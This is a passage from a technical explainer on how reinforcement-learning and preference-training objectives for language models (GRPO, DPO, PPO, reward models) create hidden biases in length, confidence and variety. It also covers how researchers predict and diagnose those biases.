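The reward for a short response is always 0.02 higher than for a long response of the same correctness. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this difference 0.04 in the half-right group and 2 in the groups where all the responses are right or all are wrong, so the preference for short answers is 50 times as strong in those two groups. Without a length penalty, those two groups would have no effect.

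The size of the penalty also cancels out in these groups. At 0.1 or 0.001 per 1,000 tokens, the advantages in the group with only right answers would still be 1 and −1. *APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives this cancellation for groups of correct answers. In the paper's own training runs with GRPO, however, the smaller of two penalties gave 4.0 percent higher accuracy and a 4.4 percent smaller reduction in length, presumably because many groups contained both right and wrong answers.

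GRPO's division by length works against the length penalty in the half-right group. Each token of the short wrong answer has a weight of −0.00098, and each token of the long one has a weight of −0.00034, so training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only about a third as much.

A length penalty can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), three of six responses are correct, and the penalty lowers the advantage of the longest correct one from 1 to −0.17. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that this is hard to avoid when 15 of 16 responses are correct. With a penalty of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, it would happen to any correct response more than 6,250 tokens longer than the group's average. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) attributes the problem to wrong answers lowering the baseline against which GRPO compares the length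 of correct ones.

The ordinary policy gradient also makes a response less likely when its reward is below average, so these negative advantages are not a mismatch. Changing the baseline does not change the gap between the advantages of two correct responses. A developer who never wants to discourage a correct answer should change the training objective.

The reward depends only on the final answer and the number of tokens, so it leaves much of the model's behavior open. A model can save tokens by dropping repetition, useful checks or the explanation that a reader needs, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Chang and colleagues found plenty of text that could be cut without harm. About 40 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B came after the model had settled on its answer. That share was still 20 to 28 percent in five models that other groups had trained to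 reason more briefly, and 14 percent in a model that Chang and colleagues penalized only for this part.

For the simulation, suppose the first token commits the model to either a short attempt that never succeeds or a long one that succeeds 5 percent of the time. The expected reward is −0.01 for the short attempt and 0.02 for the long one, so the best policy always makes the long attempt. If the model starts by choosing each half the time, about 82 percent of groups of eight contain no correct response. In those groups, the rewards for long and short attempts differ only by a 0.02 penalty on the long ones, which the division enlarges to a full-size advantage for the short ones. Averaged over all groups, this push toward short attempts is more than ten times as strong as the push toward long attempts from the remaining groups.

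GRPO would therefore teach the model to abandon the only approach that works. From the same starting point, the long attempt would have to succeed about 27 percent of the time for the update to favor it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the update favors the long attempt from the start. Two other changes would also fix the problem in this example: applying the penalty only to correct answers, as Chang and colleagues do, or discarding groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, which is part of the DAPO recipe.

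The toy problem exaggerates the danger, because real models choose their length gradually and learn from many questions at once. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports results from training models to recommend items. When the reward is the share of people who named an item, GRPO's division can give an item that one of 40 people named the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. One such run, on Llama-3.2-3B, went badly wrong after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another, on Qwen3.5-2B with a control on length, trained normally. The paper therefore describes the calculated amplification as a worst case.

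### Predictions of where training ends up

The most precise predictions so far concern rewards that depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for giving a different answer from the other responses. With these rewards, subtracting the group average changes what GRPO optimizes, because each response affects the others' rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting objective. Its main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

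Suppose GRPO compares two responses that each have a quality of 0.8, and the reward triples if they differ. Two different responses earn 2.4 each, and two identical ones earn 0.8 each. The two responses get equal rewards in both cases, so every advantage is zero and the bonus has no effect on training. In larger groups, GRPO keeps part of such a bonus, but always less than half. The share is $(K-2)/(2(K-1))$ for a group of $K$ responses, which is one third for four responses and three sevenths for eight.

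Gao and colleagues fixed their predictions before running the experiments. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B chose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. With a bonus weight of 1, the best policy would choose the options about 54, 29, 14 and 4 percent of the time. They calculated that GRPO would instead settle on the highest-quality option every time with groups of two, and 87.5 percent of the time with groups of four. In all 12 runs for which they had an exact formula, including runs with other methods and bonus weights, the final probabilities differed from the predictions by a total of at most 0.018 across the four options.

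They also trained the model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. The reward was highest when the model's answers matched the country's real distribution. They expected GRPO with two samples per question to push the model toward always giving the country's most popular answer. It did, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

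These conditions were favorable for a calculation because the answers were single letters, the reward was known exactly, and there was no KL penalty. The predictions were less exact on the survey questions, where the model gave its most common answer an average of 5 percentage points less often than predicted.

### Shared openings and the optimizer

Responses to the same prompt often begin with the same words. If all the responses in a group share an opening, it can't explain why some are right and others wrong, and its contributions to the policy gradient cancel because the advantages sum to zero. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, ACL 2026 short paper) shows that this cancellation fails when responses have different weights.

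Suppose one of four responses is correct, so that GRPO gives it the usual advantage of 1.73 and gives each wrong response −0.58. Suppose also that all four begin with the same opening. If the correct response has 200 tokens and the wrong ones have 600 each, GRPO's division by length gives each token in the opening a net weight of about +0.006. If the lengths are swapped, the weight is about −0.006. Training therefore raises or lowers the opening's probability for reasons unrelated to its quality. The effect should be small when the model already uses that opening almost every time, because its probability then has little room to change.

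An optimizer turns gradients into changes to the model's parameters. The usual choice, AdamW, keeps a running average of each parameter's recent gradients, known as momentum, and divides it by the typical size of those gradients. If two parameters have gradients of 1 and 0.01, AdamW's first step changes both by nearly the same amount. A term with a small weight in the objective can therefore affect the model much more than its weight would indicate, and the parameters don't move exactly along the gradient that the developer analyzed.

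AdamW can also cancel part of a formula, such as the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, the gradients become ten times as large, but so does the typical gradient size that AdamW divides them by, so the steps stay the same. Fontana and colleagues prove this for training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the scale matters because larger rewards count for more relative to the penalty. The result matters mainly for versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, since that division already cancels their scale.

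AdamW doesn't cancel a bias that gives some questions more weight than others, because the training code adds up the gradients from many questions before AdamW rescales the total. It may strengthen a bias late in training. Once a model answers most questions correctly, the gradients from correctness shrink, and AdamW enlarges what remains, such as the effect of a small length penalty. Sampling noise would limit this by keeping the typical gradient large.

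Momentum can carry a model past the limit that clipping is meant to set. Clipping removes a token's gradient once its probability has changed enough, but momentum uses a running average that still contains earlier gradients. With the settings Fontana and colleagues use, the first step after all the gradients have vanished is still about 92 percent as large as the last step before they vanished, and the fifth is about 67 percent as large. Together, the five steps move the model about as far as four full steps. This affects only training that takes several steps per batch, and in practice other tokens would still contribute gradients. The preprint supports these results with derivations, not training runs.

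Optimizer settings do affect the outcome of training runs. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026) raised AdamW's momentum setting on Qwen2.5-32B and got nearly 2 percentage points more accuracy than with the conventional value. They also cite 2026 work by Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that plain gradient steps can match or outperform AdamW. Neither result covers length, confidence or variety, so it is still unknown how much the optimizer contributes to the seven biases. A fair comparison of two objectives should at least use the same optimizer and settings.

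### Estimating a penalty that nobody wrote

When the algebra is too hard, a developer can try to measure the hidden bias instead. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate "implicit regularization", the tendency of a training procedure to act as if the loss contained an extra penalty.

The method relies on the gradient being zero at the minimum of a loss. Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and a loss of $(\theta-3)^2$, but training stops at $\theta=2$. The gradient there is −2, so something other than the loss determined where the model ended up. A penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$ has a gradient of $4\lambda$ at that point, which cancels the −2 if $\lambda=0.5$, so minimizing the loss plus this penalty gives $\theta=2$. In a larger network, every parameter provides such an equation, and the penalty is chosen to satisfy them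 as closely as possible. The method can also be used early in a run, by comparing individual training steps with the loss gradient.

The method recovered penalties of moderate strength that Rudoler and colleagues had added to small networks. In linear regression, it also recovered the effect that theory predicts for stopping training early. It did not work well for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. A simple penalty on the size of the parameters explained little of the remaining gradient, and networks retrained with that penalty instead of dropout did not match the originals' test performance.

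A researcher could test whether a language model trains as if its objective contained a term for length or stated confidence. Rudoler and colleagues did not try this. It would be difficult because the researcher has to guess the form of the hidden term, and the method cannot reliably separate two terms with similar gradients, such as length and repetition. Reinforcement learning would add noise, because its gradients come from sampled responses. The estimate also requires at least a short training run, so it only partly replaces a calculation made before training.

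### When the right optimum trains a worse model

An objective can have exactly the optimum its designer wants and still be a poor choice for training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems natural to train an image classifier with a loss that weights pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other conditions.

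Autor and colleagues compared weighted training with training on the ordinary loss and applying the weights to the predictions afterward. They judged both by the weighted loss, which weighted training minimizes. For pneumonia, the average loss was 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with weights applied afterward. The second approach also did better on average in their six other tests, four with chest X-rays and two with everyday images. The gap was largest for pictures of cats, where the second approach's loss was 27 percent lower.

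The explanation depends on the difference between what a model learns and what it does with that knowledge. Under the weighted loss, a model should report about 92 percent for a patient it estimates has a 10 percent chance of pneumonia, and 99 percent for a patient it estimates has a 50 percent chance. These reports are correct given the weights, but they are so similar that learning to tell the two patients apart reduces the loss very little.

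Weighting can also make learning less efficient by letting a few heavily weighted images dominate it. Autor and colleagues doubt this kind of explanation because the ordinary model did worse than the weighted one without correction to its predictions. That is weak evidence, since uncorrected predictions are fitted to a different target. The practical benefit was also smaller than the losses suggest. When they scored the final diagnoses instead of the probabilities, two of the five X-ray tests showed no average difference.

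These experiments did not involve language models, but the safe confidence rewards carry a similar risk. Giving up is never the best choice under the Brier-log hybrid, yet Qwen2.5 reached much lower accuracy on DeepMath with it than with a reward for correctness alone. Solving for the best policy would not have revealed this drop in accuracy.

### How the predictions have held up

The table lists predictions from the seven cases and the work above. "Before" means researchers had the prediction before they saw the behavior in that test.

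| Prediction | When | Information needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by length makes wrong answers longer | After | Formula for the direction; spread of lengths for the size | Held in some models, but explains only part of the growth |
| Summed log-probabilities make DPO wordier | After | Formula and preference data | Mixed |
| Pairs with high CHES scores cause more displacement | Before | Model and data | Held |
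| Right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing | After | Formula | No clean test of abstention |
| A doubled Brier term makes a model give up on hard questions | Before | Formula and success rates | Held on one dataset, went further than predicted on another, failed on two |
| Dividing by the spread of rewards makes forecasts overconfident | Before, for the Polymarket test | Formula and spread of forecasts | Held |
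| Equal rewards preserve the proportions of correct answers | Unclear | Formula and reference model | Apparently failed when a model had to pick 1 or 2 |
| GRPO with a group-dependent reward settles on a calculated policy | Before | Formula, rewards and group size | Held closely |
| GRPO's division can greatly amplify a single person's vote | Unclear | Formula and number of people | One run diverged, another trained normally |
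| A fitted penalty reproduces the effect of dropout | Before | A trained model | Failed |
| Weighting a loss by the cost of errors gives the lowest weighted loss | Before, as a common assumption | Formula | Failed in all seven tests |

The formula alone was usually enough to predict the direction of an effect, such as wrong answers getting longer. Predicting the effect's size, or whether it would appear, also required measurements such as success rates or the spread of response lengths. Even these were not always enough, since the doubled Brier term did not have its predicted effect on two datasets.

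The table probably makes calculation look more reliable than it is. Researchers are more likely to publish a theory that fits their experiments, and in most of these cases the same team made the prediction and tested it. Most tests also isolated one bias in a small model. A commercial model goes through several stages of training with different objectives, and nobody has shown that the separate predictions can be added together.

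A calculation also applies only to the formula that the code uses. A developer who checked only the published equations would have missed that PPO code divides by length, and that the KL penalty has no effect on average when the K1 estimate is in the loss.

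## How such biases are found after training

When nobody has predicted a bias, it first appears as odd behavior in a trained model. Researchers then need a measurement that shows the behavior clearly, a possible cause in the formula or the code, and a training run that tests that cause.

### Measurements that reveal a bias

Developers usually watch average reward, loss and response length during training, and these averages can hide a bias. For example, a model might be right half the time, with correct answers of 200 tokens and wrong ones of 1,000, for an average of 600. Training then raises accuracy to 75 percent and lengthens the wrong answers to 1,200 tokens. The average falls to 450, so the model appears to have become more concise. Liu and colleagues measured the length of correct and incorrect answers separately and found that GRPO's wrong answers were much longer than Dr. GRPO's.

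Park and colleagues examined verbosity after DPO by comparing the trained model's answers with those in its training data. Razin and colleagues counted refusals directly, and found why they disappeared by tracking the probability of the preferred response as well as the loss.

Bereket and Leskovec compared stated probabilities with outcomes and found overconfidence that accuracy alone did not reveal. A plot of confidence against accuracy is more informative than a single calibration error because it also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Researchers also need to check accuracy, because Tan and colleagues' best-calibrated models were the ones that no longer solved the task. To detect guessing, Kalai and colleagues counted abstentions separately from wrong answers.

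### Why single answers cannot show lost variety

A judge's scores for individual responses cannot reveal mode collapse, because a model's average score depends only on how good each response is and how often it appears, not on how much the responses differ.

A measure of variety has to compare several responses to the same prompt. One simple measure is the chance that two samples agree. In the earlier example of training without a KL penalty, two correct answers went from a 60–40 split to a 93–7 split. The chance that two correct samples agree rose from 52 to 87 percent, while every correct sample still received the maximum score.

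The number of samples matters too. An answer that a model gives 7 percent of the time is missing from about half of all sets of ten samples, but from only 3 percent of sets of fifty. Researchers also need to compare the meanings of the samples, because a model that has collapsed onto a few answers can still vary its wording.

Another method is to compare the chance that one sample is right with the chance that at least one of several is right. Dang and colleagues noticed the loss of variety during fine-tuning this way. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) sampled a small model 32 times on each of 512 grade-school mathematics questions. A single sample was right 21 percent of the time, but 77 percent of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32.

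Accuracy scores can fail to reveal a large loss of output diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites 2026 work by Pandey on deployed AI agents, whose accuracy stayed between 86 and 88 percent over five rounds of testing while the diversity of their output fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Reading the code

Some causes of bias are visible only in the training code. Liu and colleagues read the few lines that average the loss in five PPO projects and found that they divide it by response length.

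Bajaj describes a similar error in trl, a widely used training library. One setting of its GRPO code corrected the KL penalty using the average probability ratio over a whole response instead of a separate ratio for each token. If one token had become half as likely and another 1.5 times as likely, the average would be 1, and neither would get the right correction. By Bajaj's account, loss and reward looked normal throughout, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3.

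### Retraining with one term changed

These methods can only suggest a cause. The decisive test is to retrain the model from the same starting point, with the same data, reward and settings, changing only one term of the objective. If the behavior changes by more than it varies between repeated runs with the same objective, that term is a cause of it in that setup.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a reward model, using three penalty weights, including zero, and four random seeds for each. Going from no penalty to the largest one shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, raised average stated confidence from 80 to 84 percent, and lowered accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56 to 41 percent. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy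 unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected training from length to confident wording, another feature that the reward model scored highly. A simpler possibility is that the penalty removed expressions of doubt and intermediate steps directly, because they use tokens. Either way, a team that measured only length would have concluded that the penalty worked.

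When a comparison changes several terms at once, it cannot separate their effects. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions together, so Liu and colleagues' comparison could not show how much the division by length contributed. Hou trained a version that replaces only that division with a constant, but compared the accuracy of the runs, not their response lengths.

Relying on a single random seed is another weakness. The seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as which responses the model samples. When Hou trained OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, with a prompt that almost never produced correct answers at first, one seed reached 8.9 percent accuracy and the other 1.3 percent. With a better prompt, four variants of GRPO had average accuracies between 49.7 and 53.7 percent, and two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO scored 52.9 and 54.4 percent, against 52.6 percent for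 the one standard run of the same length. Theory predicts this order, as Hou notes, but if the formulas were equally good, both Dr. GRPO runs would still beat a single standard run one time in three.

A change to the formula can also change the effective learning rate, meaning how far each update moves the model. For example, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the step-size adjustment that Ge and colleagues credit with faster learning. The constant that replaces response length in Dr. GRPO can have a similar side effect. Liu and colleagues note that different constants give gradients of different sizes. AdamW largely cancels this effect because the constant scales all gradients equally.

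The learning rate can have a larger effect than the term being tested. In Hou's runs, tripling it lowered final accuracy from 52.6 to 37.2 percent, a much larger difference than any between the four variants. A fair test would try several learning rates for each formula, or compare the models at the same reward instead of after the same number of steps.

*GDPO* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of identifying what causes such a bias. It reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, models trained with GRPO produced the right format 76 percent of the time on average. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, they never did, though average accuracy fell only from 30.2 to 29.3 percent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given five runs. But removing the division changes the balance between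 the rewards and also makes the training steps smaller. Either change could have caused the result, and only runs at other learning rates would distinguish them.

Step size largely stops being a problem when researchers can calculate where training should settle, because it affects how fast a model gets there more than where it ends up. In a test with four options and groups of four, Gao and colleagues calculated that GRPO would choose the best option 87.5 percent of the time without the division and 68.6 percent with it. The model they trained with the division reached 69.5 percent.

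### Longer answers from a reward model

Retraining can also show that the formula is not the main cause of a bias. In 2023, researchers knew that models trained on preferences with PPO wrote longer answers, and many dismissed this as an artifact of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced the longer answers mainly to the reward model.

Researchers trained Llama-7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by readers' upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. To measure how much of the reward gain came from longer responses, they grouped responses into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. Only 2 percent of the gain on WebGPT remained after this control for length, compared with 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack.

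In another test, researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored responses only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters preferred the resulting model to the original 56 percent of the time, almost the same as the 58 percent for the model trained with the learned reward.

To separate the reward model from the optimizer, Singhal and colleagues first kept the reward model and changed PPO, for example by tripling the weight of the KL penalty. Then they kept PPO and retrained the reward model on balanced data, in which the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter. The table gives the average response length in tokens:

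| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Larger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 | 249 | 82 |
| Reward model trained on balanced data | – | 148 | 82 |

The changes to PPO often limited how much response length grew, but responses still ended up longer than before training, and reward was lower. Balancing the Stack data made responses shorter than before training, and simulated raters preferred them to standard PPO's responses 57 percent of the time. PPO can therefore shorten responses when the reward model no longer gives longer ones higher scores.

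Singhal and colleagues used trl, one of the five projects in which Liu and colleagues found the division by response length, so the division was probably present in all these runs. It did not make responses grow on the balanced Stack data.

The other two datasets are less conclusive. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model agreed with the raters only 52.6 percent of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, its scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length, compared with 0.67 before balancing. In the original data, the longer response was preferred in only 56 to 63 percent of pairs, but training on this modest imbalance produced reward models whose scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with length.

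Later work supports the view that reward models exaggerate what raters want. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and collected human judgments of 100 pairs for each feature. Across five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Some preference for length may still be reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, and leaves open whether the correct correlation with length is zero.

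Correcting a reward model for length can show how much it has learned besides length. In *One Bias After Another*, this correction lowered the older DeBERTa model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 83.7 to 46.6 percent. Its accuracy on concise ones was then 45.8 percent, so the model seems to have relied on little besides length. The correction raised a newer model's accuracy on verbose solutions, which it had undervalued, from 56.2 to 75.5 percent without lowering its accuracy on concise ones.

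Good results on a fixed test set do not guarantee good results in training. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a 2024 length correction raised the average score of 33 reward models on a standard benchmark by 3.11 points. When Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction on five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But training compares responses to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five models now favored shorter answers. In three of those four, this preference was stronger than the model's original bias toward longer or shorter answers.

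### Three findings that failed further tests

Even a careful comparison of a model before and after training can produce false results. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, a study of fact-checking by language models, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) describe three that misled them. They asked whether post-training, the stages after pretraining, makes a model more likely to call a claim false when the person posting it has a lower-status job. They showed models political claims already known to be true or false, paired with invented profiles, such as a line cook's or an accountant's, and measured how the probability of the answer "False" changed. On their scale, 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points when that probability is near 50%.

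One apparent effect came almost entirely from rescaling. Training makes models better at telling true claims from false ones, so AlDahoul and Zaki allowed for this by multiplying the gap between jobs before training by about 2.5, then subtracting the result from the gap after training. One 7B model then showed an effect of +0.069, although the raw change was only +0.011, and −0.007 on new claims. Working backward from these figures gives a gap of about −0.04 before training and −0.03 after. Subtracting 2.5 times −0.04 from −0.03 gives +0.07.

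Another problem was that training changed the models' reactions to details that have nothing to do with truth. The reaction to an emoji of the poster's favorite color moved by up to 0.029, as large as the effect of the job. A change of this size therefore means little unless it is compared with the change for an irrelevant detail.

The last problem was a test that had stopped working without any visible error. Five of the 11 models tested failed basic checks, yet each still produced plausible-looking effects. Some could hardly separate true claims from false ones, and one put at most 3 percent of its probability on the words "True" and "False" after training.

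One finding held up. Doubt about lower-status posters rose by less than one percentage point in two models trained with Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. It did not rise in the model that Meta trained from the same pretrained Llama.

AlDahoul and Zaki advise auditors to report raw changes first and to compare them with the changes caused by several irrelevant details. Before interpreting a model's results, auditors should check that it answers in the right format, can do the task and reacts to a cue that should matter, such as a record of false posts. They should also test more than one recipe, choose the analysis in advance and confirm unexpected patterns on new items.

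Calibration error has a similar problem. In the earlier runs, it fell mainly because accuracy rose, so researchers should report average confidence and accuracy separately.

### What outsiders can test

Open releases let outsiders do much of this work. The Allen Institute has published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for Tülu 3 and OLMo-2 after each main stage of training. In OLMo-2 32B, AlDahoul and Zaki found that the doubt about lower-status posters had reached its full size after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning come later, so their formulas cannot have created it. In Tülu-3 70B, a little over half of the change was present by then, and the later stages added the rest.

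Comparing checkpoints shows which training stage introduced a bias, but not which term in the objective or which dataset caused it. AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 conversations used for fine-tuning and found no single source of the effect. They left the decisive test, retraining with and without the suspected data, for future work.

Small models can be retrained with modest compute. All of Hou's runs on OLMo-2 1B, released in 2025, took about 100 GPU-hours in total, and the code and records are public. Liu and colleagues released the code for a 7B reasoning model that took 27 hours to train on eight GPUs. With releases like these, an outsider could run the missing comparison of response lengths with and without GRPO's division.

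When a developer publishes neither the objective nor intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can only study the model's behavior. AlDahoul and Zaki sent 36,000 requests to each of seven commercial models and found that none doubted lower-status posters more than higher-status ones. Even if they had found such an effect, they could not have attributed it to training, because they had no earlier versions of the models to compare. Six of the seven services also returned no token probabilities, so they could not track the probability of a preferred response in those models.

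An outsider can test a commercial model by sampling many answers to one prompt, comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers, and plotting the model's stated confidence against its accuracy. Repeating these tests on each new release can show when a behavior changed, but the cause may be unclear because the data, raters and formula may all have changed at once. Training an open model with the suspected formula can test whether the formula can produce the behavior, but not whether it did so in the commercial model.

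Outsiders can also ask developers for measurements instead of the full training recipe. A developer could publish the length and variety of the model's responses, its stated confidence and its refusal rates before and after each stage of training. Outsiders could use these to narrow down which stage introduced a bias, without the developer revealing the objective.
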